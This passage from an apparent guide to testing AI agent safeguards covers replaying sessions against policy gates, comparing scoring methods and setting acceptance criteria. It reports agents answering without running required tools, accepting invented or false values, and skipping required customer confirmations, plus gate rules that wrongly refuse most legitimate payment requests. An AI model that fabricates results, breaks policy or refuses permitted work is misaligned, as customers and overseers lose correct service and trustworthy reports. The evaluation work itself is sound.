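2. Run the new rules over each session in order, updating the facts as the live gate would.
3. For each pair of a rule and a tool, compute the share of calls that the rule would have refused.
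4. Flag any pair that refuses at least 90%.

Testing revealed a telecom rule that would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests for overdue bills in successful sessions (95.9%). About half of all successful sessions included such a request, so the rule would have done considerable damage. The same condition also guarded the tool that restores a customer's phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. Deleting the whole rule would have removed this sensible protection, so the repair should apply only to the condition's use with the payment-request tool.

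The 90% line catches only gross errors. No airline or shop rule reached it, although one airline rule refused 5 of 6 bookings and another check refused 31 of 43 flight changes. Most of those refusals enforced the requirement for a fresh "yes" before each change, which the ungated agent had often ignored. But the rule that wrongly refuses cabin upgrades also stayed below the line, so a builder should read the refusals of any pair with a high refusal rate, even if it wasn't flagged.

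Replay cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal, because the recording continues as if the call had not been refused. The live agent might have asked the customer and succeeded, or got stuck. A successful session can also contain a forbidden call that the scoring missed, so some refusals in it are correct. Replay also cannot test rules for tools that the recordings never use. The recordings contained no calls to send compensation certificates, so Yu and colleagues report that rule as unobserved rather than as passed.

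After replay, the gate still needs a live trial, first on tasks where a mistake is cheap.

### Choosing how to score

These comparisons mean little if the scoring accepts wrong answers. Gurram scored 306 runs of Gemini 2.0 Flash in two ways. Matching the answers against a reference text marked 63.4% of the runs correct, while checking what the agent had done marked 5.6% correct.

One reference text was just "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so an answer with an invented temperature could pass by mentioning Mumbai. Gurram's validator, a program with no model in it, asks four questions:

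1. Did the agent run every tool that the task needs?
2. Did the calls that ran have the right arguments?
3. If the task changes records, did they end up in the right state?
4. Does the answer contain the required values, and do the correct tool results support them?

Gemini 2.0 Flash had run no tool in 94% of these sessions. The choice of method also changed the ranking of the models:

| Model | Text matching | Majority of three model judges | Checking calls, state and values |
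|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3% | 48.6% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2% | 34.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.2% | 43.1% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.4% | 29.4% | 5.6% |

Human graders can misjudge runs when they see only a vague reference. Gurram's program graded 18 of 85 runs differently from the majority of three annotators. The correct tool results supported the program in 16 of those runs and the annotators in none, and the other two were unclear.

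The answer key also needs checking. In 360 of 945 tasks, the stored list of expected calls contradicted the user's request, for example by naming another product, so Gurram worked out the expected calls from the request. This depended on simulated tools that return the same data every time. With live data, the harness has to save each result during the run so that a program can check the answer against it later.

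Even a check of the final records can miss a rule broken along the way. In the shop tests by Yu and colleagues, 52 of 239 successful runs without the gate had broken a rule, compared with 11 of 229 with it. The overall success rate fell slightly with the gate, but the rate of success without any violation rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. Most of that rise disappears if one "yes" may cover several announced changes, so the builder has to decide what the policy means before scoring the runs.

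Some judgements still need a model, such as whether an agent accepted a false value or was only checking it. He and colleagues gave a model judge a description of the injected fault, and the judge marked the agent as relying on the fault in 16 of 20 runs where the agent hadn't. Before using such a judge, a builder should test it on runs where a fault is present but the agent handled it well.

### Acceptance criteria

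The log has to contain enough to repeat the scoring:

- the versions of the model, prompt, tools, harness and rules
- each tool result as it arrived, and what the model received
- each call as the model wrote it, and as the harness ran it
- each check's verdict, its reason and the facts it read
- the final report and the resulting state of the records

Gurram's runs with open-weight models kept only the final answers, so the program could apply only its fourth question, which is a looser test than the full check. On 1,040 other runs that it could score both ways, the program accepted 49.4% of answers using that question alone, compared with 41.5% using the full check.

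The required precision of a gate depends on what its errors cost. If q is its precision in real use, L the loss from a wrong action and B the cost of a wrongful block, then blocking pays when:

```
q × L  >  (1 − q) × B,    that is, when    q  >  B / (B + L)
```

Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $200 and a wrongful block costs $5 of staff time. The gate then pays for itself at any precision above 5/205, or 2.4%. If a wrong email label costs 10 cents and a wrongful block costs 40 cents, the gate needs a precision above 80%. Even a gate as poor as the one for baggage, with 40 errors in 42 rejections, could be worth running on refunds, though it would be better to fix it.

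The limit on fabrication should follow the same logic, and it determines how many runs the test needs. If a safeguard lets through no fabrications in n independent runs, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A limit of 3% needs about 100 clean runs, and a limit of 1% needs about 300. Repeats of one task count for less because they are not independent, but they are still worth running because an agent's behavior can vary between runs. He and colleagues found that in 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs, the same agent with the same fault differed between attempts in whether it saw the contradicting evidence in time, late or never.

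A safeguard that passes its tests with one model may fail them with another. In all 29 runs with the false report of a changed flight, GPT-5.6 Luna had the unchanged reservation in its context before it relied on the report. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not have the reservation in its context in any of its 30 runs. A builder who replaced the first model with the second would lose an undocumented check.

| What changed | What to run again |
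|---|---|
| The model, its version or its prompt | The whole fault suite and the gate audit |
| A tool, its API or its schema | That tool's faults and controls, and a replay of the rules that guard it |
| The harness or framework | The whole suite, with attention to long results and error flags |
| The policy or a gate's code | A replay of old sessions, the gate audit and a live trial |
| Nothing known, but the rate of blocks rises or falls sharply | A review of recent blocks, then the cases for the tools involved |
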